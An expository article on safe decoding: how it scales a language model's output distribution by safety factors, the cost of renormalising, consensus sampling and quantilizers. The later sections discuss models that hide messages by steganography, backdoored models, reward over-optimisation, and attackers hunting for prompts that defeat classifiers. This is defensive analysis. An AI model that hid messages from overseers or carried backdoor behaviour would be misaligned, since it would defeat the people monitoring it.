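# Multiplying a base model by safety factors, and the normalisation problem

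## The base model, the safety factor and the normaliser

A language model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible replies and draws each reply from it. One way to make the replies safer without changing the model is to multiply each reply's probability by a score for how safe the reply is, then divide by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one again. This constant, called the normaliser, is the sum of probability times score over every reply the model could give. For replies longer than a few tokens, the sum has too many terms to compute directly. Practical methods estimate it or work around it, and several of them end up sampling from a different distribution than the intended one.

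### From next tokens to whole outputs

The starting point is a pretrained generative model, the base model. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one of them, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole output y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

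p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Scoring a finished output takes little computation, since a 100-token output requires multiplying only 100 numbers. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one as long as generation always stops eventually. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that forcing the end token at a maximum length guarantees this.

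### The factor and the target

The safety factor φ(x,y) is a non-negative score for output y to prompt x. A hard factor takes only the values 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), for example 0 for any reply that contains a curse word. A soft factor takes graded values. The usual soft factor is exp(reward/β), where the reward is a number from a second model that rates replies and β is a positive constant; the smaller β is, the more a difference in reward counts. Multiplying by the factor and rescaling gives the target distribution, the one a builder wants to sample from:

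target(y|x) = p(y|x) φ(x,y) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of p(y|x) φ(x,y) over all outputs y

Z(x) is the normaliser, which many papers call the partition function. It must be finite, which holds whenever the factor has an upper bound. It must also be above zero. If the base model gives no probability to any allowed output, Z(x) is zero and the target distribution is undefined. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form but multiplies several scores into a single factor, so a zero from any one score forbids the output.

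The normaliser cancels when comparing two outputs to the same prompt. The ratio of their target probabilities is the ratio of their base probabilities times the ratio of their factors, both of which can be computed. With a hard factor, the second ratio is 1 for two allowed outputs, so their relative odds don't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a base model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass the check, the first is still 100 times more likely under the target. The filter removes outputs but preserves the base model's knowledge about the rest, which is the main argument for targeting this distribution rather than another that also obeys the rule.

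The formula is also Bayes' rule if φ(x,y) is read as the probability that a judge would pass output y. The base model is then the prior, the distribution of replies before safety is considered, and the factor is the likelihood. The target is the posterior, the distribution of replies given that the judge passed them, and Z(x) is the overall probability that a reply from the base model passes. A factor such as exp(reward/β) can exceed 1, so it must be divided by its largest possible value before it can be read as a probability. This divides Z(x) by the same value and leaves the target unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this reading to the common practice of fine-tuning a model for reward with a penalty for drifting from its original distribution, and shows that the best possible result of that training is this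 posterior.

### A two-token example

In a toy example that can be solved by hand, every output has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second determines whether the output is safe, which it is with probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. The hard factor allows only safe outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Factor | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
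| A, safe | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 52.9% |
| A, unsafe | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, safe | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 47.1% |
| B, unsafe | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 0.17 | 100% |

The base model opens with A nine times out of ten. Under the target distribution, A and B are about equally likely, because most of what follows A is unsafe and the safety factor removes it.

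### Why nobody can add up the normaliser

The sum in the toy case has four terms. For outputs of exactly 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 50,000¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, computed a sum of this kind for the small model DistilGPT2, with the single prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. They wanted the total probability of outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words, which is one minus Z for the hard factor that forbids those words. One evaluation of the network gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so they needed one evaluation for the prompt and one for each acceptable first token, about 50,000 in all. A third token would raise the number of evaluations to around 2.5 billion.

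The normaliser can sometimes be computed without enumerating every output. In a Markov model, where the next word depends only on the last two or three, partial outputs that end in the same words have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities, so dynamic programming can sum over them as a group. The next token of a neural language model may depend on the entire text so far, which rules out this grouping. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing the normaliser exactly is #P-hard for such models. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known.

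Their proof uses a formula with m true-or-false variables and a model that writes m random bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the output ends there; otherwise, the model adds one extra token before ending. The factor allows only outputs of length m + 1, counting the end token. Z is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute Z exactly could count the solutions. The factor only checks length, so all the difficulty comes from the model. But this is a worst case, with a model designed to make Z hard to compute, and the result concerns exact values. A usable estimate for an ordinary prompt may still be possible.

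An estimate for one prompt does not carry over to the next because each prompt has its own normaliser, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) stress in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The same factor might give a Z close to 1 for a request for a cake recipe and close to 0 for an attempt to trick the model into something dangerous. The whole-sentence models of Rosenfeld and colleagues (2001), described in the survey *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, multiply a simple starting model by an exponential score for the whole sentence. Those models have no prompt, so they need only one normalising constant for all sentences.

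### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target without requiring Z. With a hard factor, it draws a complete output from the base model, keeps it if the factor allows it, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Each try produces a particular allowed output y with probability p(y|x), and some allowed output with probability Z(x). A kept output is therefore y with probability p(y|x)/Z(x), which is its probability under the target.

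The normaliser Z is the acceptance rate, so the procedure takes 1/Z tries on average, or 5.9 in the toy case. If the base model already answers a prompt safely 99% of the time, the average is only 1.01 tries. Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many domains with strict formats, such as program code, so the procedure must generate more than a hundred full outputs on average for each one it keeps. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B for balanced strings of brackets, with limits on length and nesting. The model's total probability of producing a valid string was about 10⁻⁷, or one success in ten million tries.

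For a soft factor with upper bound M, rejection sampling keeps each draw with probability φ(x,y)/M, so the acceptance rate is Z(x)/M. A factor that gives very high scores to very rare outputs makes M large compared with Z(x), which raises the expected number of tries, M/Z(x).

### How far the target is from the base model

The standard measure of distance between two distributions P and Q in this field is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

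KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all outputs y of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average log-ratio of P's probability to Q's over draws from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of P and Q. In the toy case, the first token is A or B with probabilities 0.529 and 0.471 under the target, and 0.9 and 0.1 under the base model. For this token alone, KL(target‖base) is 0.45 nats and KL(base‖target) is 0.32. The two differ much more on whole outputs, where KL(base‖target) is infinite because the base model gives 83% of its probability to outputs that have zero probability under the target.

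In the other order, the divergence is finite. Under a hard factor, every allowed output has a target probability 1/Z times its base probability, so KL(target‖base) = −ln Z, which is 1.77 nats in the toy case. The exponential of this divergence, 1/Z, is the average number of tries that rejection sampling needs.

Kim and colleagues use the measure to justify the target itself. Take any distribution P that never produces a forbidden output. Substituting the definition of the target into the formula gives

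KL(P‖base) = KL(P‖target) + KL(target‖base)

The first term on the right is never negative, so no distribution that obeys the rules is closer to the base model, in this sense, than the target. A builder could make the toy model perfectly safe by always returning the safe output that starts with B, but that distribution is 2.53 nats from the base model, 0.75 nats farther than the target.

### The exact next-token rule

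Rejection sampling has to generate a whole output before it can reject it. Steering the model while it writes would waste less computation, and an exact formula for this exists. The formula needs one new quantity, the prefix value V, which is the average safety factor of the complete outputs that the base model would produce from a given partial output. In the toy case, V is 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. Before the first token, V is the average over all the base model's outputs, which is Z. For a finished output, V is that output's safety factor.

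Now take a partial output s. Its probability under the target is the sum of the target probabilities of everything that starts with s. Each of those outputs has the base probability of s as a common part, and what remains, summed over all continuations, is the prefix value:

target(s|x) = p(s|x) V(s) / Z(x)

Write the same line for s followed by a further token v, and divide it by the line for s. Z cancels, and the next-token probability under the target comes out as

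target(v|x, s) = p(v|x, s) × V(s followed by v) / V(s)

That is the base probability times the prefix value after the token, divided by the prefix value before it. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) derive the rule for hard factors directly from Bayes' rule, with V as the probability that the output will end up valid. Probability theorists call this construction a Doob h-transform. In the toy case, the first token should be A with probability 0.9 × 0.1/0.17 = 0.529 and B with probability 0.1 × 0.8/0.17 = 0.471, and the safe continuation then gets probability 1 after either token, which agrees with the table. The rule works for any length because the intermediate prefix values cancel in the product over all tokens, leaving only the safety factor in the numerator and Z in the denominator to multiply the base probability.

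Under the rule, the probability of an early token depends on what tends to follow it. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a ban on the word "malaria". If a sentence opens by saying that mosquitoes raise the risk of something, the target must make that opening less likely, even though "malaria" could appear only many words later.

The rule replaces one unknown sum, Z, with a great many. At every step it needs V(s), the normaliser that makes the next-token probabilities after the prefix s add up to one, and the value after each of the 50,000 candidate tokens. Over a 100-token output that comes to five million prefix values, and the ones near the start are sums nearly as long as Z. Loula and colleagues therefore call exact prefix values typically intractable "much like Z". V(s) has many names: "expected future potential" in their paper, "future validity" for Nie and colleagues, "continuation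 mass" for Pachet and Roy, and "optimal twist function" in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues.

There is no need to sum over possible continuations when the factor depends only on the opening of the output. If the reply must begin with a fixed sentence, for instance, one can write that sentence and let the base model continue from there. In other cases, the factor as well as the model can make the computation difficult. Nie and colleagues prove that computing prefix values is #P-hard even for a base model that draws every token without regard to context, when the factor tests whether the output fits an arbitrary context-free grammar (a set of nested formation rules like those of a programming language).

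Training a network to produce the exact next-token probabilities doesn't work in general either. Kim and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, some efficient base models and efficient checks have a target that no efficient token-by-token model can match. Their base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the check accepts only correct solutions, so every puzzle that appears under the target has a solution. A network that matched the target would give positive probability to solvable puzzles and zero to the others. Its probabilities could then be used to tell whether a puzzle is solvable, a problem believed to have no fast method. Safety checks on everyday replies don't look much like this, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular system. Still, a claim to sample exactly from the target token by token has to rest on some special structure in the model or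 the factor.

### What a builder has to decide

Korbak and colleagues separate defining the target from approximating it. The builder first chooses the factor, which fixes the target for every prompt. If the factor lets harmful replies through, even a perfect sampler will produce them. The builder then chooses a method, either a sampler that corrects the base model's outputs at run time or a training procedure that moves the model itself towards the target. Finally, the builder decides how to check the result. An estimate of the KL divergence to the target can reveal a poor sampler, but because the factor defines the target, someone has to judge the replies to find out whether the factor is poor.

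## Choosing the factor, and whether to renormalise or refuse

A safety factor lowers the probability of some outputs. The builder must choose how much to lower each one and where the removed probability goes. Dividing by Z spreads it over the remaining outputs in proportion to their existing probabilities. The alternative is to assign it to refusal, so the system sometimes returns no substantive output.

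### Hard and soft factors

In the two-token example, 17% of the base model's outputs are safe, and the hard factor removes the other 83%. A soft factor exp(reward/β), with a reward of 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, multiplies the weight of safe outputs by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of unsafe outputs unchanged. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, and 39.8% of the target probability is still on unsafe outputs. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, which leaves about 0.02% on unsafe outputs.

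These percentages hold for one prompt only. A soft factor divides the odds of an unsafe output by a fixed number, so the remaining risk depends on the base model's odds. If the base model is safe only 1% of the time, β = 0.1 leaves 0.45% of outputs unsafe, twenty times as much as in the toy case.

Soft factors make sense when outputs differ in degree, as a curt reply differs from an insulting one. They also always give a target distribution, even for a prompt where the base model never produces an allowed output. But a bad output can still be likely under the target if the base model gives it a high enough probability. If one output has a reward 1 lower than another but e^(1/β) times its base probability, the two are equally likely under the target. Outputs that must never appear therefore need a hard factor, which a builder can multiply by a soft one to rank the remaining outputs.

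Soft factors are also more sensitive to errors in the reward. A hard factor that wrongly passes an unsafe output gives it the same weight as a safe one. But if a reward model wrongly gives an unsafe output a reward of 2 where good outputs get 1, then at β = 0.1 its soft factor is 22,000 times theirs. Capping the reward at 1 prevents this. Training a model towards such a reward carries the same danger, known as reward over-optimisation.

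### Multiplying several factors

Builders often have several checks, and the obvious way to combine them is to multiply them. With hard factors, adding the same check twice changes nothing. But builders can overestimate how much the combined checks catch. Two classifiers that each miss 5% of unsafe outputs will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same outputs.

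Duplicating a soft factor does change the target. Multiplying exp(reward/β) by itself gives exp(2 × reward/β), which is the same as halving β. In the toy case with β = 0.5, this cuts the unsafe share from 39.8% to 8.2%. The builder could have got the same result by setting β to 0.25. Doubling the exponent also doubles any error in the reward. Partial duplicates are harder to notice. If one factor scores toxicity and another politeness, a blunt but harmless reply loses weight twice for its bluntness.

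The same thing happens when the factors are probabilities of passing a judge. Suppose two judges each pass a borderline reply half the time and always agree. The reply passes both with probability 0.5, but the product of the two factors is 0.25. Fitting one classifier to all the scores, using labelled outputs, is safer than multiplying separately calibrated scores.

There is plenty of evidence that automatic judges share their errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, each at the average rate of 50.7%, the figure would have been about 15%. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers, to 53.4%.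 On the science questions in GPQA, the same change cut that rate by a quarter, so the value of extra judges has to be measured for each task.

Choosing judges from different companies helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors when language models judge AI agents' actions. One cause is a shared bias. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the strongest weakness shared by a set of open-weight judges was position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict.

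### Dividing by Z amplifies the classifier's mistakes

Suppose the hard factor comes from a classifier that passes every safe output but also 5% of the unsafe ones. In the toy case, an output now passes with probability Z = 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.2115. A system that draws once and refuses if the draw fails returns an unsafe output 4.2% of the time. Renormalising divides the probability of every output that passes by 0.2115, including the unsafe ones, so 19.6% of the returned outputs are unsafe.

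| Safe share of base outputs | Unsafe, one draw | Refused, one draw | Unsafe, renormalised | 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.05% | 1.01 |
| 17% | 4.2% | 78.9% | 19.6% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 94.1% | 83.2% | 16.8 |

With one draw, the risk is at most 5% on any prompt, because the classifier misses only one in twenty unsafe outputs. Renormalising removes that limit. When only 1% of base outputs are safe, 83% of the renormalised outputs are unsafe, even with the same classifier. Getting that figure below 1% would require a classifier that misses at most one in about 9,800 unsafe outputs. Someone trying to extract harmful text will look for prompts where the base model's outputs are rarely safe.

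The miss rate can also change when the base model does. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks whose unit tests act as the filter. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. So a builder who upgrades the base model has to measure the classifier's miss rate again.

The same amplification can occur during generation, for example in value-filtered decoding, which drops tokens with a low estimated prefix value and renormalises the rest.

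### Leaving the probability on refusal

Refusing needs no normaliser, because the system makes one attempt at rejection sampling and refuses if that attempt fails. If the factor never exceeds 1, each output has probability p(y|x)φ(x,y), and refusal has the remaining 1 − Z. No output becomes more likely than under the base model, so no kind of harm becomes more frequent, including kinds the classifier's designers never thought of.

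But refusing doesn't improve the answers the system does give. In the toy case, 19.6% of the answers are unsafe whichever method the builder uses. The 4.2% is lower because it counts unsafe answers per request, and the system answers only 21% of requests. A user who can resubmit a refused prompt until the system answers in effect samples from the renormalised distribution, so the protection depends on limiting retries.

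Limiting the number of draws is a compromise between renormalising and refusing. If the system draws up to N outputs and refuses when all of them fail, the probability of an unsafe answer is the unsafe share among passing outputs times 1 − (1−Z)^N. Iyengar derives this formula for correct answers, and the same reasoning applies to unsafe ones. In the toy case, this probability is 4.2% with one draw, 7.4% with two and 13.6% with five.

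In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the effect of extra draws on program code. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task, filtered them with the standard tests, and checked the survivors against a more thorough test suite. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that had passed the filter lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a wrong program lost more than a correct one earned, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the filter on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. A safety filter should behave similarly, since the prompts that need the most retries are those where the base model rarely gives a safe output.

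### Consensus sampling

Some harms are invisible in the output. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or text (steganography), and some schemes provably hide it from any efficient inspection of the output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models instead of a classifier. They reason that an output is probably harmless if models that don't share a hidden purpose would also have produced it with similar probability.

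The builder supplies k models, a number s of them to count on as safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Nobody has to know which s models are the safe ones. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

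The algorithm returns the first output it accepts, and refuses if it accepts none in R rounds. If three models, two of them safe, assign an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006, the acceptance probability is the mean of the two lowest divided by the mean of all three, which is 0.007/0.008, or 87.5%. If the third model assigns 0.3 to an output with a hidden message, and the safe models each assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts that output about once in every 100,000 times it is drawn.

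This again multiplies a base distribution, the even mixture of the k models, by a factor, the acceptance probability. Their product, g(y), is the average of the s smallest probabilities. The sum of g(y) over all outputs, Z, is the probability that a single round returns something, so the algorithm refuses with probability (1−Z)^R.

The proof of the safety guarantee is short. A single round returns y with probability g(y), so R rounds return it with probability at most R × g(y). And g(y) cannot exceed the average probability that any fixed group of s models assigns to y, because g(y) averages the s smallest values. Taking the s safest models as the group and adding up over all unsafe outputs gives

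risk ≤ R × the average risk of the s safest models

If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million risk per round, the total risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write one down.

Z no longer appears in the bound, but it still affects how often the model refuses and how much the risk can grow. The probability of returning y is the renormalised probability g(y)/Z times the probability of answering within R rounds, 1 − (1−Z)^R. Compared with the safest models, the risk therefore grows by a factor of at most (1 − (1−Z)^R)/Z. For Z = 0.1, this factor is 1 with one round (90% refusals) and 4.1 with five rounds (59% refusals). With unlimited rounds, it reaches 1/Z = 10 and the model never refuses.

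Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method has a better worst case at the same refusal rate. Any distribution that never refuses and differs from g(y)/Z must give some output more probability than g(y)/Z does, because both sum to one. That output may be the harmful one, and the s models that give it the least probability may be the safe ones, in which case the distribution's risk is more than 1/Z times theirs. Refusing part of the time shrinks every method's worst case in proportion. The result assumes the builder knows nothing about which models to trust, and one with better information could do better.

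### The precursor in copyright protection

The construction extends a method for limiting the copying of copyrighted works, from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They split the training data so that each copyrighted work falls in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities and divide it by Z, the overlap between the two distributions, which equals one minus their total variation distance. For any given work, one of the models was not trained on it and could reproduce it only by accident, so the smaller probability is tiny. After the division, any event is at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under that model.

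In the paper's simplest example, each of two models recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise samples from the same harmless distribution. Taking the minimum of their probabilities removes both works and leaves half the total probability, so Z is 0.5. Renormalising then restores the harmless distribution exactly.

Their more practical version starts from a model trained on all the data. It accepts a draw only if the full model's probability is at most 2^k times that of each protected model, and otherwise draws again until one passes. It therefore renormalises and never refuses. If ν is the acceptance probability, the bound becomes 2^k/ν times the risk of the model without access. A stricter threshold lowers both 2^k and ν, so the builder cannot reduce the bound indefinitely by tightening the filter.

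*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers one prompt that doesn't depend on the training data, and it no longer holds when a user sends many prompts and combines the responses. Consensus sampling has the same weakness. One response can leak at most log₂(R+1) bits of a secret, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the leakage can add up over repeated calls.

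### Experiments, and the problem of small overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm, consensus sampling, on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. Of three sources, two generated images normally and the other hid a 20-digit card number in each image, so picking a source at random is unsafe a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no image with a hidden number. It refused 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%.

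They also acknowledge that the setting was easy. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third put all its probability on its own image, which made that image stand out. Under these conditions Z is about one half, so the formula predicts refusal rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates match these within the noise of a small sample. In a second experiment, with random 64-bit strings, the algorithm suppressed longer hidden messages more strongly because they are less likely to appear by chance.

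Separately trained language models are a much harder case. Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way on different data. Small differences in habit are enough to cause this. Suppose two models write identical text, except that one uses the serial comma 90% of the time and the other 10%. If each model chooses independently for each of 20 lists, their overlap is about eight in a million. If each model instead repeats its choice from the first list, the overlap is 0.2. Kalai and colleagues expect good models to behave more like the second case, since they adapt to the text so far.

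With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, the probability of refusal is at most 0.9^R after R rounds, or 35% after ten. With an overlap of eight in a million, the algorithm could refuse almost every time. Overlap is larger for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the text from hints supplied by larger models. They also describe a version that accepts candidates up to 2^L times more readily, but its risk bound is 2^L times larger.

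Raising the overlap can undermine the other requirement, that s models are safe. Similar models agree more often, but they are also more likely to fail on the same prompt. Consensus sampling is well suited to defending against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. It is poorly suited to jailbreak prompts, since many already work across models from different developers.

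### Removing the refusals

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes the candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest of the probabilities assigned by the n models, and it returns the candidate with the largest sum.

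The risk is then at most R times the average risk of the safe models, plus (1−Z)^R × ρ, where ρ is the probability that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the added term as negligible because (1−Z)^R shrinks as R grows. It does shrink for a fixed Z, but with Z = 0.001, (1−Z)^R is still 0.99 after nine rounds, so nearly every answer comes from the fallback. The proof does not limit ρ.

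The fallback can favour the wrong candidate, because an unsafe model can assign arbitrarily high probability to its own output. In the image experiment above, with two rounds, the fallback would return an image with the hidden number whenever either rejected candidate contained it. This would happen for 22% of all prompts, compared with almost none under refusal and 33% for a source picked at random. With four rounds, the rate would fall to 3.7%.

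In the paper's simulations, with fewer than half of the models unsafe, the "safe rate" (the proportion of requests answered by a safe model) rises from 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling to 82.9% for the new method. Every refusal therefore counts as a failure. Ordinary consensus sampling refused 71.8% of requests and gave answers from unsafe models to 7.8%. The new method refused none, and 17.1% of its answers came from unsafe models. Removing refusal quadrupled the answers from safe models and roughly doubled those from unsafe ones. When the unsafe models colluded, a safe model answered only 1.5% of requests under ordinary consensus sampling, compared with 67.9% under the new method. These figures measure which models answered, not whether the answers were harmful, so they do not contradict the earlier bound.

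### Quantilizers

A builder can also fix 1/Z in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents whose goals may be badly specified. Her q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated utility and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to base probability. This is a hard factor whose cut-off moves with the prompt so that Z always equals q.

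A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. Expected harm of any kind, even a kind the builder never specified, therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Among all methods that stay within this limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated utility.

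The limit is only as good as the base distribution. If the base model causes some harm once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. In the toy case, where 83% of base outputs are unsafe, the limit is useless. Even a quantilizer that ranks outputs perfectly by safety and keeps the top half is unsafe 66% of the time, because only 17% of the base outputs are safe. Limits for successive decisions also multiply, so ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a harm that depends on the whole sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

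*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much the estimate can undervalue an action. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Carey then trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, using a deliberately flawed score. On all three tasks, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the score. But only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, and only on one task. On the other two, quantilizing was somewhat worse than imitating.

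### When to renormalise

Refusal also has drawbacks. A person who asks about a drug overdose and gets no answer may come to harm, and frequent refusals send users to systems with weaker safeguards. Classifiers also reject good outputs. Iyengar reports a case in which software agents attempted to fix real bugs and a language model scored each proposed fix. With a single attempt per bug, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the proportion of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

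Refusal may also add little safety if the judges make the same errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had a panel of four models answer only when all four agreed. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.5% but left 15% of the questions unanswered. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models often agreed on a wrong answer.

For a single prompt, let a safe answer be worth 1, a refusal 0, and an unsafe answer −c. Drawing until an output passes is then better than refusing if the unsafe share among passing outputs is below 1/(1+c). With the classifier that misses 5% of unsafe outputs, the toy prompt justifies renormalising only if c is less than about 4. The limit is about 2,000 when 99% of base outputs are safe. When only 1% are safe, it is 0.2, so the system should refuse if an unsafe answer would do any serious harm.

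A builder rarely knows these shares for a new prompt, but limiting the number of draws makes the refusal rate depend on them automatically. With a limit of three draws, the system refuses the 99% prompt less than once in a million times and the 1% prompt 83% of the time. It still gives an unsafe answer to the 1% prompt 14% of the time, compared with 5% if it stopped after one draw.

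## Reweighting one token at a time

The exact next-token rule needs prefix values, which usually take too much computation. The methods that need the least computation replace them with a yes-or-no check, a ratio of probabilities from two small models, or a trained classifier's estimate. In this procedure, called local reweighting, the program multiplies the base probabilities by these token factors at each step, divides the products by their sum over the vocabulary, and draws a token. Each sum has about 50,000 terms, and the program never has to discard a finished output.

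### Masking

Masking gives each token a factor of 0 or 1. People mainly use it to make models write in a strict format, such as program code or JSON, a notation for structured data. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser uses the grammar and the output so far to find which tokens may come next, and every other token gets probability zero. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the masked tokens as those that provably lead to outputs outside the grammar. A token therefore stays if it has at least one valid completion, however unlikely that completion is.

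When used for safety, such a mask acts late, because almost any partial reply could still end harmlessly. If the mask bans the word "malaria", the model can write a whole sentence leading up to the word before the mask blocks it.

In the two-token example, both A and B can lead to a safe output, so the mask doesn't change the first token's probabilities, and the model generates A first 90% of the time. The mask then removes the unsafe second token, so the model outputs "A, safe" with probability 90%, compared with 52.9% under the target. KL(masked‖target) is 0.32 nats.

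### The product of local normalisers

Let z₁ be the total base probability of the tokens that the mask allows at the first step, z₂ the total at the second step, and so on. These are the local normalisers. Each step divides by one of them, so an allowed output y has probability

masked(y|x) = p(y|x) / (z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ)

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give this identity in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The target divides by Z(x) instead, so

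masked(y|x) / target(y|x) = Z(x) / (z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ)

Z(x) is the same for every output, but the product of local normalisers varies. In the toy case, Z(x) is 0.17, while the product is 0.1 for "A, safe" and 0.8 for "B, safe". Masking therefore gives "A, safe" 0.17/0.1 = 1.7 times its target probability and "B, safe" 0.17/0.8 ≈ 0.21 times its target probability.

The product is small when the mask removes most of the model's probability. Masking therefore gives too much probability to text that was safe only because of the mask, and too little to text that would probably have been safe without it.

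*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five random bits. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so each of the 17 allowed strings should have probability 1/17. But the first bit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four bits to 0, although the model gave each a probability of one half. As a result, 00000 comes out half the time.

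Nie and colleagues prove that a masked step is exact only if every allowed token has the same prefix value. A small local normaliser does not by itself cause an error. For example, if every reply must open with the same sentence, the local normalisers for that sentence may be tiny, but they cancel because they are the same for all allowed outputs.

Rewriting the grammar doesn't help either, because the masked distribution depends only on which strings are valid, as Alpay and Senturk show. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, also doesn't help. A small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, which reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. With a mask in place, it reproduces the masked distribution. In 33 tests by Nie and colleagues, the samples matched the masked distribution closely.

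Nie and colleagues also measured the distance from the target distribution using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. For the model Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it was between 0.17 and 0.68. For balanced brackets it was 0.996, so the two distributions barely overlapped.

Masking can also fail to produce a valid output. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit, with the mask allowing every step. To their knowledge, no widely used masking system, including the OpenAI API, guarantees a valid output within a given length. They address this by using a finite automaton to look ahead.

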